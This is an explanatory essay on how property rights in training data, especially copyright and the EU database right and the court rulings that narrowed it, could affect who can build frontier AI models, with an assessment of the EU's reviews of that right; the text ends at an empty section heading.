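# How property rights in training data would shape who can build frontier models

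## What would it mean to own training data?

Training data are the text, images, code, recordings and examples from which an AI model learns. Owning them here means having the right to forbid others to train on them or to charge others for doing so. How far anyone holds such a right is unsettled. American newspapers are suing AI developers who trained on their articles without permission, and governments are weighing new rules. Since 1996 the European Union has given database makers a similar property right, meant to raise investment, but the European Commission's reviews of 2005 and 2018 found no proven effect.

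Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. EU law has a similar category, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* describes as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models posing systemic risks". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached the EU market on 3 September 2026, was a frontier model at its release.

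### What goes into a frontier model

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has obliged developers to publish a summary of the content on which they trained each general-purpose model. The aim, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, is to let copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The summaries are short and often vague, but they do show what kinds of data developers use. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It drew on five kinds of source:

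- OpenAI scraped the web, using both Common Crawl, a public repository of copied web pages, and its own crawler, GPTBot.
- Partnerships with outside companies may give it archives and metadata that are not public. Asked whether it had bought commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", and added that it does not seek partnerships solely for data that are already public.
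- Experienced professionals wrote examples of knowledge work for it.
- Users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding product, supplied records of their conversations, unless they had opted out.
- Other models generated text, images, audio and video. Some were OpenAI's own earlier models, such as GPT-5.6, and some came from third parties that OpenAI does not name.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, similarly lists crawled pages, licensed datasets, chats that users allowed Anthropic to keep, and synthetic data, plus physical texts it acquired.

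A single ownership rule would affect these sources differently because different people made them for different reasons. Millions of people wrote the web pages, mostly without thinking of AI. A publisher assembled the archive over decades. Hired professionals wrote the examples, and people looking for answers produced the conversations.

### The layers on one article

Many legal and practical controls can cover the same piece of journalism. In 2019 The New York Times published a five-part series on predatory lending in New York's taxi industry, which took 18 months, 600 interviews and more than 100 requests for records. In its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) against Microsoft and OpenAI, the paper alleges that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 would recite large portions of the series word for word with little prompting. OpenAI answers that such copying is rare and that its expert found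 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Both claims come from parties to a lawsuit.

Copyright covers the wording of the series but not the facts, so a rival may report the same loans in its own words. It binds everybody, including a developer who took the text from Common Crawl and never visited the Times's site. Its most important limit in American law is fair use, which allows some copying without permission and which judges apply case by case on four factors. Whether training qualifies is the central issue in the Times case. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that news companies whose claims cover 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November 2026. By then the US government had sided with OpenAI on fair use. The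 Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief for neither party. It argued that training was probably fair, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not. On that view, a developer could probably train a chatbot on the taxi series without permission, but would probably need permission for the chatbot to fetch and reproduce the articles.

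A database right covers the archive that contains the article. The Times has compiled its articles back to 1851, at what it calls significant cost. Under the EU's right, the maker of such an archive can stop others from taking a substantial part of it, even where copyright in the individual items has expired. The United States has no equivalent, and the EU limits its right to makers based in Europe, so the right could protect an archive in Hamburg but does not protect the Times's. Like copyright, it binds people who have never dealt with the maker.

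Terms of use are a contract, so they bind only those who accept them. The Times's terms limit copying, but they don't bind someone who gets the text from a third party without accepting the terms. A platform can also use its terms to reserve its users' content for itself. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, points out that Google trains its models on YouTube videos and has told other companies that doing the same would violate YouTube's terms.

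Technical barriers protect data by making it harder to get. The Times has had a paywall since 2011, though it shows registered readers some articles free and lets search engines index the site. Many sites also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all pages, but crawlers can ignore it. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to follow these requests and did not design it to get around paywalls. Some laws punish people for breaking digital locks, but they are of little use against someone who finds a copy that is already unlocked.

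Secrecy can protect only unpublished material, which for the taxi series means the interview notes and drafts. Trade secret law helps against theft and broken confidences, but gives no claim against someone who learns the same facts honestly. Developers rely on secrecy too. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, in the 39 EU summaries it located, no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the official template asks for them. A newspaper that wants to enforce its copyright may therefore have trouble finding out whether a developer has copied its articles.

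Of these layers, only copyright and the database right bind people who have neither signed a contract nor broken into a system. Most proposals to create "ownership" of training data would extend one of these two rights or add another like them.

Data protection law can also give rights to people who neither wrote nor own a work, such as the taxi drivers in the series. If the drivers lived in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would let them ask a company what personal data it holds about them and, in some circumstances, object to its use or demand deletion, with exceptions for journalism. But they could not sell one developer exclusive rights to the facts of their lives. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) note in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that the GDPR gives individuals rights over personal data without any mechanism for collective action or market exchange.

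### Forbidding a use, or charging for it

Lawmakers could give the Times a say over training in two different ways. One is an exclusive right, which would require developers to get permission before they train on its articles. The Times could then refuse any offer, sell permission to only one developer, or charge different prices for different uses. It already charges different prices through a clearing house, where a business pays about ten dollars to photocopy an article and several thousand to post it on a commercial website for a year.

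A payment right is a right to be paid for a use that the holder cannot forbid. The developer trains on the taxi series without asking and then owes a sum fixed by a statute, a public body or a court. Because the Times cannot refuse anyone, it cannot grant exclusivity either. American copyright law has a similar rule for songs, under which anyone may record a new version of a released song by paying a set rate. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a model from earlier work that points toward a similar rule for AI, under which developers may train and the rights holders they harm may seek compensation afterwards.

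With an exclusive right, an owner can close a source to everyone else by refusing to license it or by signing an exclusive contract. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most data licences so far are non-exclusive, but that buyers pay a premium for exclusivity. A payment right keeps the source open, but somebody has to set the price without a market to guide them, and somebody has to know which works a developer used. OpenAI is seeking a third outcome in court, in which training is fair use and the Times can neither forbid it nor charge for it.

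### Access against incentive

Most economic arguments about data start from the fact that data are nonrival: many people can use them at once without using them up. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast data with a kilogram of rice, which is gone once someone has eaten it. Ten companies can train on the taxi series without making it less useful to an eleventh. Excluding a company from data that already exist is therefore wasteful, because the company loses a benefit and nobody else gets more data.

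Jones and Tonetti put this into a growth model. A firm's output is *Y* = *D*^η × *L*, where *D* is the data it can use, *L* is its labour, and η measures how much data matter. Each sale produces a new piece of data, as each trip in a self-driving car does, and the firm's stock of usable data is *D* = [α*x* + (1 − α)*x̃N*] × *Y*. Here *x* is the share of its own data that the firm uses, *x̃* is the share it gets of every other firm's data, *N* is the number of firms, and α is the weight of its own data against everybody else's. If firms share data, each learns from a pool that grows with the whole economy, but if they don't, *x̃* is zero, *N* drops out, and each learns only from its own customers. With Jones and Tonetti's illustrative numbers, long-run consumption per person grows by 0.79 percent a year when data circulate widely and by 0.67 percent when the law forbids selling data. They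 warn against reading these as estimates for a real economy.

The paper also covers who should own the data. In its model, a firm that owns its customers' data sells some of it, but less than would be best for society, because each sale makes it more likely that a competitor will drive the firm out of business. That loss matters less to society, because a new firm replaces the old one, so firms hoard more data than they should. For example, each hospital trains diagnostic software on images from its own patients, although software trained on images from every patient in the country would be better. If patients owned the images, they could sell them to every interested hospital and researcher while withholding any they wanted to keep private. In the paper's numerical examples, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible arrangement. *Consumers should own their data*, by the same authors,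 makes the same case for a general audience, with the example of Tesla drivers who also sell their driving data to Waymo.

The conclusion depends on some strong assumptions, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge. The main one is that consumers cannot commit to selling their data to a single firm. If they could, a rich company might buy exclusive access, and it would matter much less who held the right at the start. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* also objects that the result depends on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that data can wear out in practice, as when a test loses its value because its answers have leaked into training sets.

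A newspaper fits the model badly for a more basic reason. In the model, data are a by-product of purchases, so nobody needs a reward for making them. That is roughly true of chat records but not of the taxi series. A publisher also differs from the model's consumers because it can promise exclusivity, and if it fears that chatbots will replace it, it has the same motive as a hoarding firm to withhold its work.

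The other half of the trade-off is the supply of new work. The Times publishes more than 250 original articles a day and had about 2,600 people working directly on its journalism at the end of 2022. It argues that if anyone may take its work without paying, there will be less money for reporting and so less reporting. The logic is sound, but the size of the effect is an empirical question, and it probably depends on how much good material already exists. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* cites a model by Yang and Zhang (2025) in which generous fair use raises welfare while training data are abundant and becomes counterproductive when new human work is scarce.

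The incentive argument also applies only to data that do not exist yet. The Times did not pay for its 2019 taxi series in the hope of training fees from ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Economists made this point about a 1998 law that added twenty years to American copyrights, on old works as well as new ones. When opponents challenged it in the Supreme Court, seventeen economists, including Akerlof and Arrow, filed a brief. They argue in *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* that the law's benefits were highly unlikely to outweigh its costs. According to *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, a critical reply, they reasoned that authors discount revenue from the added years so heavily that it has almost no value to them, while the costs to everyone else begin at once. At an interest rate of 7 percent, a dollar due in eighty years is worth less than half a cent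 today. And a longer term adds no incentive at all to create a work that already exists. The Court upheld the law on constitutional grounds.

Publishers have a reasonable answer. They held copyright in 2019 and may have counted on it to cover uses that nobody had yet invented, and writers deciding what to make next will look at how the law treats what they made before. Payment for old archives could affect new work through those expectations, or by keeping a struggling newsroom open. This is a weaker link than a direct reward, though, and the money may miss the people it is supposed to encourage. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 pay the original creators. (Fairness is a separate ground for payment, and does not depend on incentives at all.)

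The case for a new right is weakest where buyers already pay in advance, as when a developer hires physicians to write medical examples and protects the data with a contract and some secrecy. It is strongest for costly new work that its makers must publish to sell, and that anyone can then copy.

The new work that a right encourages has to be weighed against the uses it prevents, and for AI two of the losses could be large. New data rights could leave frontier development to fewer firms, because a company that already builds frontier models has money, users and years of accumulated data, while an entrant, meaning a firm still trying to build its first, may have none of these and face the same bill. The rights could also change how people share safety-relevant data, meaning the training corpora, incident reports, tests and hazardous scientific data that researchers and regulators need to find,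 measure or prevent harm from AI.

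## What did the EU database right protect, and how did courts narrow it?

European lawmakers faced this trade-off in the early 1990s, when databases were mostly directories, legal and financial archives and, increasingly, CD-ROMs. Their countries protected such collections very unequally. British copyright covered a compilation if its maker had put enough labour into it, a standard lawyers call "sweat of the brow". Most continental countries, including France, required originality, which useful databases seldom have because users want them complete and in a predictable order.

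The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) recounts that the Commission wanted the same rules in every member state and more investment, above all to close the gap in database production with the United States. Part of its evidence was that Britain, with its generous protection, had a significant lead over other member states. That is suggestive at best, since Britain also had the English language and a large financial industry that buys data. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) nevertheless states that investment in modern storage and processing systems "will not take place" in Europe without stable and uniform protection. The reason it gives is that databases take a lot of money and work to make but cost very little to copy.

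The directive limited copyright to databases whose selection or arrangement is original. For the rest, it created a new right, the database right, which lawyers call sui generis ("of its own kind"). Member states had until 1 January 1998 to put the directive into national law.

### What the maker of a database can forbid

Under the directive, a database is any collection of separate items, arranged systematically or methodically, from which a user can retrieve each item individually. Both a card index and an online archive qualify. The maker is whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing, so a subcontractor who types in the entries has no claim. To get the right, the maker must show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The investment may be money, time or effort, and the directive sets no minimum figure. The maker does not have to register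 the database.

The right covers extraction and re-utilisation. Extraction means transferring all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium, so downloading a database counts. Re-utilisation means making all or a substantial part available to the public. A part can be substantial because of its size or because of the investment behind it. People with lawful access to a published database may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and any contract term to the contrary is void. However, the maker can stop repeated and systematic taking of insubstantial parts if it conflicts with normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's interests.

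Copyright in a database covers only the selection and arrangement of its contents. The database right protects the contents themselves, but only against being taken from that particular database. This is consistent with the directive's preamble, in which the European Union stated that it was creating no new right in the data. If a company phones every restaurant in Vienna to ask for its opening hours, a rival may not copy the list but may phone the same restaurants.

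Protection lasts fifteen years from the January after the maker completes the database, or from the January after publication if the maker publishes it within that period. A database completed and published in June 2026 would be protected until the beginning of 2042. A substantial new investment gives the resulting database a fresh term, and a thorough check of the existing contents can count as such an investment. COMMUNIA (2017), an association that campaigns for the public domain, objects that a database under constant maintenance might never lose its protection.

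Only EU nationals and residents, and companies with a real base in the EU, can hold the right. The preamble offers it to foreigners if their countries protect European databases comparably, which gave other governments a reason to pass a similar law.

The exceptions are narrow and optional. A member state may let lawful users copy a substantial part of a published non-electronic database for private purposes. It may let them extract (but not re-utilise) a substantial part of any published database to illustrate teaching or for scientific research, if they name the source and the purpose is non-commercial. It may allow both extraction and re-utilisation for public security or for administrative and judicial procedures. COMMUNIA complains that these exceptions exclude research in companies and vary from country to country.

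The Commission's 1992 proposal would also have required database makers to license their contents on fair and non-discriminatory terms when nobody could obtain the same material from another source. This was the obvious remedy for lock-up, where a right keeps others from data they need and cannot get elsewhere. It would have turned the exclusive right into something close to a right to payment in those cases. The final directive dropped this requirement. It instead requires the Commission to report every three years on whether the right has harmed competition enough to justify "non-voluntary licensing arrangements". The reviews of 2005 and 2018 led to no such arrangements.

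### Creating data does not count

The British Horseracing Board, which organised racing in Britain, kept a database of horses, owners, jockeys and races. According to the Court of Appeal's *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005), the database cost a little over a quarter of the Board's £15 million yearly spending, and fees brought in £1.2 million. The bookmaker William Hill showed the runners in each race on its betting website, taking them from newspapers and from a subscription service that drew on the Board's database. The Board sued, and the English court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. That court decided it together with three cases in which a company called Fixtures Marketing was trying to make foreign betting firms pay for the fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues, which covered around 2,000 matches a season.

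All four cases depended on the meaning of "obtaining". The Court of Justice (2004) explained in its press release that investment in obtaining covers the resources a maker spends on finding and collecting existing materials, but not the resources spent on creating them. A football league decides when clubs will play each other, so it does not have to find out the dates, and writing them in a list takes no separate effort. It also does not have to check the list against anything. The database right therefore did not protect the fixture lists.

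The racing database was different, since nobody disputed that the right protected it as a whole. But the Board had spent its money on deciding the time and place of each race and checking who was entitled to enter each horse, and the Court treated those checks as part of creating the entries. The Board had made no investment in the lists of runners that William Hill took beyond what it spent creating them, so they weren't a substantial part of the database, however valuable they were to a bookmaker. William Hill took small parts every day, but it could never have rebuilt the whole database that way. When the case returned to London in 2005, the Court of Appeal found for William Hill.

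The Court relied on the directive's wording and purpose, but the result also makes economic sense. A league has to draw up its fixtures to play them, so it would make the list even without a property right. Because nobody else can make the list, a right would give the league a monopoly without producing more data. The Board's accounts support this reasoning. Its fees covered less than a third of the database's cost, and it evidently kept the database mainly because it could not run racing without it.

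The line between collecting and creating data is hard to draw for measurements. A weather station could be seen as collecting temperatures that exist anyway or as creating new readings. In 2010, Germany's highest civil court took the first view, which is more generous to database makers, when it protected a motorway toll operator's records of lorry journeys.

### Contracts where the right does not reach

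A database that the right does not protect is not necessarily free to use. PR Aviation ran a website where travellers could compare low-cost airlines' fares and book flights for a commission. It automatically collected fares from data behind Ryanair's website. Visitors to that website had to tick a box accepting terms that banned commercial scraping without a licence. The Dutch appeal court found that Ryanair had not shown the substantial investment that the right requires, and that its data were not original enough for copyright. Ryanair then relied on its website's terms.

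In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), PR Aviation argued that the directive guarantees lawful users certain freedoms and voids contract terms that remove them. The Court of Justice held that these guarantees exist only to balance the rights the directive grants, so they do not apply when a database's maker has neither copyright nor the database right. In that case, only national law limits the contract.

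This produces the odd result, as PR Aviation pointed out, that the owner of an unprotected database is freer to restrict its users than the owner of a protected one. The Court answered that protection is still worth having because it arises automatically and needs no prior agreement. That is a good answer for a maker whose data might reach a copier through third parties, but a weaker one for a company that can make every visitor accept its terms.

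Taken together, the 2004 and 2015 rulings did less to open up data than the first of them did alone. Timetables, fares and fixture lists tend to fall outside the right because their owners create them. For the same reason there is often no second source, and the owner may impose by contract the restrictions that it cannot impose by property. (The freedom that PR Aviation wanted was modest anyway. Even from a protected database, a lawful user may take only small parts, and not systematically in a way that harms the maker.)

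### No infringement without harm

The third ruling concerned a database that the right may well protect. CV-Online, which runs a Latvian website of job advertisements, sued Melons, another Latvian company. Melons ran a search engine that copied such sites to its own server, let people search them all at once, and linked to the original advertisements.

In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the Court of Justice first held that Melons had extracted the contents of websites by copying them to its own server, and re-utilised them by letting the public search them. Those are the two acts the right covers, and under earlier case law they would have nearly established infringement. In 2013 the Court had ruled against a search engine that passed its users' queries to other sites in real time, because it came close to being a parasitic competing product.

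This time the Court added that a maker can forbid these acts only if they threaten its chance of recouping its investment through the normal operation of the database. National courts must weigh that risk against the interest of users and competitors in accessing the information and building new products from it. The Court noted that sites like Melons's make information easier to search and prices easier to compare. It left the Latvian court to decide whether CV-Online had made a substantial investment and whether Melons put it at risk.

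Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis right's infringement*, a commentary by the legal scholars Husovec and Derclaye, describes a significant shift, because database makers now have to prove significant detriment to their investment or the risk of it, which may be hard. The scholars expect the change to matter most when a use brings large benefits to others at little risk to the maker, as when journalists reuse public data. They doubt that courts will excuse a use that seriously threatens the investment, however useful it is. The test is vague, and a firm that wants to copy a database has to guess at the maker's finances to know in advance whether it may.

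### Rights that lawmakers decided against

The United States came close to passing a similar law but never did. In 1991 its Supreme Court held that copyright does not protect facts, and that the labour of compiling them into a telephone directory does not change this. Databases therefore had less protection in the United States than in Britain, even though Europe was trying to catch up with the United States. A 1996 bill would have given database makers 25 years of protection. The House of Representatives passed a narrower bill in 1998, but it didn't survive negotiations with the Senate, and further attempts up to 2004 also failed. Libraries, scientific societies and some technology companies opposed these bills. American database owners rely instead on contracts, technical barriers and whatever copyright they have.

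A modern tractor records its speed, its fuel use and the state of the soil, and after 2004 it was doubtful whether anyone held a database right in such records. In January 2017 the European Commission suggested a "data producer's right" for non-personal data generated by machines. The owner or long-term user of a machine, such as a farmer who leases a tractor, could have licensed the data and forbidden others to use them. The Commission also mentioned a weaker version, which would only have let the holder act against people who had misappropriated the data.

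The idea lasted little more than a year. Most respondents to the Commission's consultation did not want it, and in April 2018 the Commission reported that businesses cared more about getting access to data than about who owned it. Any choice of owner would also have been somewhat arbitrary, because the tractor maker, the sensor supplier and the farmer all have a hand in the data. And the tractor produces the records anyway, so ownership isn't needed as an incentive to create them, much as with fixture lists.

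The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to obtain the data those products generate and to share them with others. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data from a connected product or related service within the Act's scope, so a manufacturer cannot use that right to block access to the records on its servers. For tractors, cars and smart thermostats, this is the opposite of the answer given in the German toll case. The Act does not change the protection of databases outside its scope, which include most text for training AI.

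Public bodies have lost some of the right as well. Since a 2019 directive, they may not use it to stop people reusing documents covered by the EU's open data rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would fold several data laws into the Data Act. The marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) leaves Article 43 unchanged. *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, a July 2026 note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, still described the changes as proposals.

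### One web corpus under these rules

Suppose a company in Lyon crawls fifty million public web pages, removes duplicates and spam, labels each page by language and topic, and sells access to AI developers. No ruling settles every question this raises under the EU database right, but the rules make some of the answers fairly clear.

The corpus is probably a database, since each page is a separate item that a customer can look up. (A file of shuffled text fragments with no index might not be.) The pages already existed, so the cost of finding and collecting them counts as investment in obtaining. Indexing and labelling count as investment in presentation. A French court would decide, as a question of fact, whether the total investment is substantial. A company that ran a standard crawler over a weekend would find that harder to prove than one that spent a year on the work. If the investment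 is substantial, the company has the right, because it is based in the EU. Common Crawl has a very similar collection but does not have the right, because it is American.

The right does not give the company ownership of the pages. Their authors keep the copyright, and anyone else may crawl the same sites. This is the main reason a right in a web corpus would usually block access to less material than a right in the underlying works. The exception is pages that have since disappeared from the web, for which the corpus may be the only remaining source.

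If the company also pays physicians to write 20,000 answers to medical questions, those answers may be the most expensive part of its data per word, but under the 2004 rulings the cost of writing them does not count toward the database right. Writing the answers is creation, and having a second physician check each one before it goes in very likely is too. The company would have to show a separate investment in arranging the collection or in checking it later. Text that a model generates raises the same problem. The physicians' answers may well have copyright, but the database right protects investment in collecting existing text more readily than investment in producing new text.

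A developer then downloads the whole corpus without paying and trains a model on it. Under the reasoning in *CV-Online*, the download is extraction because it copies the contents to another server. Training itself is harder to classify. The model would re-utilise the corpus only if it made a substantial part of the contents available to the public, and a model that occasionally recites a page does not do that. So the company's claim would rest mainly on the copy the developer made before training.

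The company would also have to show harm. Its whole business is selling access to developers, so a developer that takes the corpus without paying threatens the income that was meant to repay the investment. A job board would have a weaker claim. It depends on employers' fees and visitors, and it loses little when a general chatbot is trained on its old advertisements, unless people start asking the chatbot for vacancies. Its owner might reply that the job board could have sold a licence too. If courts accept that as harm, nearly every unpaid use harms the maker and the 2021 condition means little. The Court's reference to the *normal* operation of the database suggests that courts should look at how the maker earns its money, but the Court has not said so explicitly.

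The right exists only within the EU, so a developer that copies and trains on servers in Texas may be outside its reach.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions, which also apply to the database right, that let people copy works to analyse them by computer without permission. The first lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine anything they can lawfully access for scientific research, and contracts cannot override it. The second lets everyone else, including commercial developers, mine what they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out, by machine-readable means for online content. Developers rely on this second exception for training, but some rights holders dispute that it covers training.

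If it does, the company in Lyon has lost its claim over any pages it put online without a reservation. Adding a few lines of machine-readable text would restore the claim, and a commercial developer would need a licence again. Both forms of the exception cover extraction but not re-utilisation, so a developer or university allowed to train on the corpus still may not publish it, even for people who want to check what the model learned from.

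## Did the EU right raise investment in databases, or lock data up?

The European Commission reviewed the database right in December 2005 and April 2018 and found no proven effect. The reviews rely on surveys of interested parties and on a single commercial directory, so the weight of that finding depends on what those sources can show.

### The 2005 review

In August and September 2005 the Commission sent an online questionnaire to 500 database producers in Western Europe, and 101 replied. Bitton (2008), in *Exploring European Union Copyright Policy Through the Lens of the Database Directive*, reports that three-quarters of the respondents knew of the right, and that 80 percent of those felt "protected" or "well protected" by it. Respondents also said it had made databases easier to market and cheaper to protect. But the respondents hold the right themselves, and the fifth of producers who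 replied probably cared about it more than the rest. A producer can also feel well protected without having invested any more.

The Commission measured database production using the Gale Directory of Databases, the largest directory of its kind. The Copyright Evidence catalogue entry on the review, *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, gives the number of EU databases in the directory as 3,092 in 1998, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. The Commission concluded that production had fallen back to its level before the directive.

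The year 1998 is a doubtful starting point. Britain, Germany and Sweden had put the directive into national law by the deadline of 1 January 1998, and several other countries followed later that year, while Ireland and Luxembourg took until 2001. If publishers responded quickly, the 1998 figure already includes part of the effect the Commission was looking for.

There is some evidence that the EU right raised investment in databases. In "Europe's Database Experiment" (*Science*, 2001), Maurer, Hugenholtz and Onsrud counted the companies entering the database market each year in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. According to Bitton, the number jumped in the three European countries after they adopted the directive, but not in the United States, and then returned to its earlier level. In *Database Protection and Academic Research*, a talk at the US State Department, Onsrud (2001)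 described a related study by Maurer for the Canadian government. Using Gale data on 1,164 database providers in Canada and the same four countries from 1993 to 2001, Maurer also found a one-time boost in the number of databases, with growth back at its old rate from 1999.

A one-time jump could still matter. Suppose a country has 100 database firms and normally gains five a year, but gains 25 in the year the law changes. If none closes, it will have 20 more firms in every later year than it would otherwise have had, even though growth has returned to normal. Bitton points out that counts of new entrants cannot rule out such a lasting gain. But some companies may have brought forward plans they already had. And Gale's totals for 2004 suggest that Europe did not keep whatever it gained around 1998, at least in the number of databases.

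### A comparison with the United States

To separate the effect of the right from other changes in publishing at the time, such as the spread of the internet, researchers usually compare Europe with a place that went through the same changes without adopting the right. The United States is the obvious candidate. If *E* is the number of European databases and *A* the number of American ones, the estimated effect is *E*/*A* after the law changed divided by *E*/*A* before. Anything that multiplied both numbers equally cancels out. The world total also cancels, so shares of the world's databases work as well as counts.

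The shares below come from the 2005 review, as Bitton reports them, and the 2013 counts come from the European Commission's 2018 review. The American figures for 1996 and 2001 cover all of North America.

| Year | Europe | America | European databases per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 22% | 69% | 32 |
| 2001 | 34% | 60% | 57 |
| 2002 | 33% | 62% | 53 |
| 2004 | 24% | 72% | 33 |
| 2013 | 4,684 entries | 14,604 entries | 32 |

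Whether the EU right appears to have increased the number of databases depends on the year the comparison ends. In 2001 Europe had 78 percent more databases than it would have had if it had kept pace with North America since 1996. The gain was about 5 percent in 2004 and below 1 percent in 2013, and rounding in the published shares could account for either of these later figures.

The Commission was more pessimistic in 2005, writing that the right appeared to have had the opposite of its intended effect and that the ratio of European to American production had fallen from nearly 1:2 in 1996 to 1:3 in 2004. But the 1996 production shares in the same review give a ratio of about 1:3, and Canada's industry was surely too small to explain the difference. Based on those shares, Europe's position relative to America was roughly the same in 2004 as in 1996.

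### What the counts leave out

The counts behind this comparison are weak. Database makers do not have to register, so nobody knows how many databases the right protects. The Commission had to use a list of the databases that Gale's editors knew about, whether or not the right covered them. Gale, an American publisher, may have covered its home market more thoroughly.

The EU wanted more investment, which a count of directory entries doesn't measure. A publisher that spends ten million euros improving an existing legal database adds no entry, while another that puts an old catalogue on a disc may add one. In a public consultation for the 2018 review, 93 percent of the database owners who answered said they had produced more content and more databases over the previous ten years. Gale's European count both rose and fell during that decade.

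Digitisation distorts the entry counts further. Around 2000, publishers began to replace separate CD-ROMs with portals that let subscribers search many databases at once. A publisher that merged twelve discs into one portal might drop from twelve entries to one while giving its customers more. Digitisation can also raise the count. The Commission interprets the sharp rise in European entries between 2004 and 2008 as a sign that traditional databases were moving online.

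The shares imply that American entries rose from about 7,200 in 2001 to about 9,300 in 2004, while European entries fell by almost a thousand. The technology slump that began around 2001 can't explain this difference if it hit both sides of the Atlantic equally. The cause was something particular to Europe, or to the way Gale covered it.

In Britain, Europe's largest database producer, the database right mostly replaced the old "sweat of the brow" copyright, so it should have changed little there even if legal protection matters a great deal. It should have had a larger effect in countries such as France, where protection for unoriginal databases was new. Yet British output rose overall between 1996 and 2004, while the total for Western Europe barely moved between 1998 and 2004. This is evidence against the right's effectiveness, though the Commission also pointed out that Britain had a mature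 industry and the advantage of publishing in English, which complicates the comparison.

### "No proven effect" and "no effect"

A modest benefit could easily go undetected in the counts. If the right had raised European production by 5 percent, it would have added about 150 databases to the 2004 total. That total had just changed by almost a thousand in three years for reasons nobody has established, so no analyst could have detected the extra 150.

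The evidence is stronger against the directive's broader claim that Europe would get no such investment without the right. Europe did not close the gap with the United States, where producers did well without any such right. People expected the Supreme Court's 1991 Feist ruling on telephone directories to weaken compilers' incentives, but the book chapter *Footprints of Feist in European Database Directive* reports that investment continued to flow into electronic databases. American producers had other advantages, including a huge market with one language, so their success does not prove that protection is useless, but it does show that a large database industry can grow without it.

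European officials were slow to accept that they had little evidence of the right's benefits. Beunen (2007) recounts in *Protection for databases*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden, that the EU was still promoting the right at the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2002. The EU told delegates that European database markets had "grown at enormous rates" since the directive, but gave no figures.

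### What database makers said in 2017

The 2018 review consulted more people. The Commission's public consultation drew 113 responses in the summer of 2017. Its consultants then ran an online survey that drew 171 responses, 105 from makers and users of databases and 66 from experts. They also interviewed 19 people and held a workshop in Brussels. They looked for better statistics than Gale's and asked the industry for some, but found none.

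In the public consultation, 50.8 percent of the owners who answered thought that the right had encouraged investment in advanced information processing or stimulated the production of databases. Only 67 owners took part, so this majority was 34 people or organisations at most. Among all respondents, 41.3 percent agreed and 45.2 percent disagreed. (Six associations from the transport sector sent in identical answers.)

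In the consultants' online survey, most database makers said the directive had not influenced their decisions to invest in collecting data, setting up a database or checking its contents. More than half also thought it had not raised investment or the number of databases in the EU as a whole.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Respondents to the consultation judged whether the right encouraged investment in general, and an owner can believe that it encourages others without being influenced by it. Makers who answered the survey described their own decisions, which they know more about. They also had a reason to praise a right that benefits them, so their less favorable answer is more credible than the enthusiasm of 2005.

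However, only about a quarter of the makers in the survey sold or licensed their databases. Many others gave them away or built them for internal use, and would not expect a property right to affect their plans. But in the consultation, every publisher who answered the question said that the right had stimulated production. Publishers were the makers the EU had in mind in 1996, though only 17 respondents came from that sector.

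### The publishers' case

Publishers value the right most because it applies to people their contracts do not bind. Database makers at the Brussels workshop said they use contracts to manage clients and the database right to deal with third parties. In the consultation, 72 percent of owners said they relied on contracts always or in most cases, and 58 percent said the same of the database right.

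Some commercial publishers also prefer having the same right throughout the EU to the "patchwork" of protections they rely on elsewhere, according to the consultants' report, *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (Fisher, Chicot and colleagues, 2018).

Defenders of the right could also argue that surveys about investment decisions miss its effect because investors may take legal protection for granted. A firm that builds a warehouse would hardly mention the law against theft as a reason, although it might not build one in a country without such a law. This argument is reasonable, but experts told the consultants that companies generally ignore the right when they write contracts and turn to it mainly in disputes, which is hard to reconcile with it. The Commission concluded that existing protection, contracts above all, might already give database makers enough incentive.

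This leaves a weaker argument for the right, based on fairness or convenience. Copying somebody's costly database may be wrong even if the maker would have built it anyway, and the right lets the maker bring a claim without proving theft or a broken contract. In its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (2018), the European Commission judged both the costs and the benefits of the right to be moderate, with the benefits apparently higher. That judgement rests largely on self-reports from interested parties.

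### Did the right lock data up?

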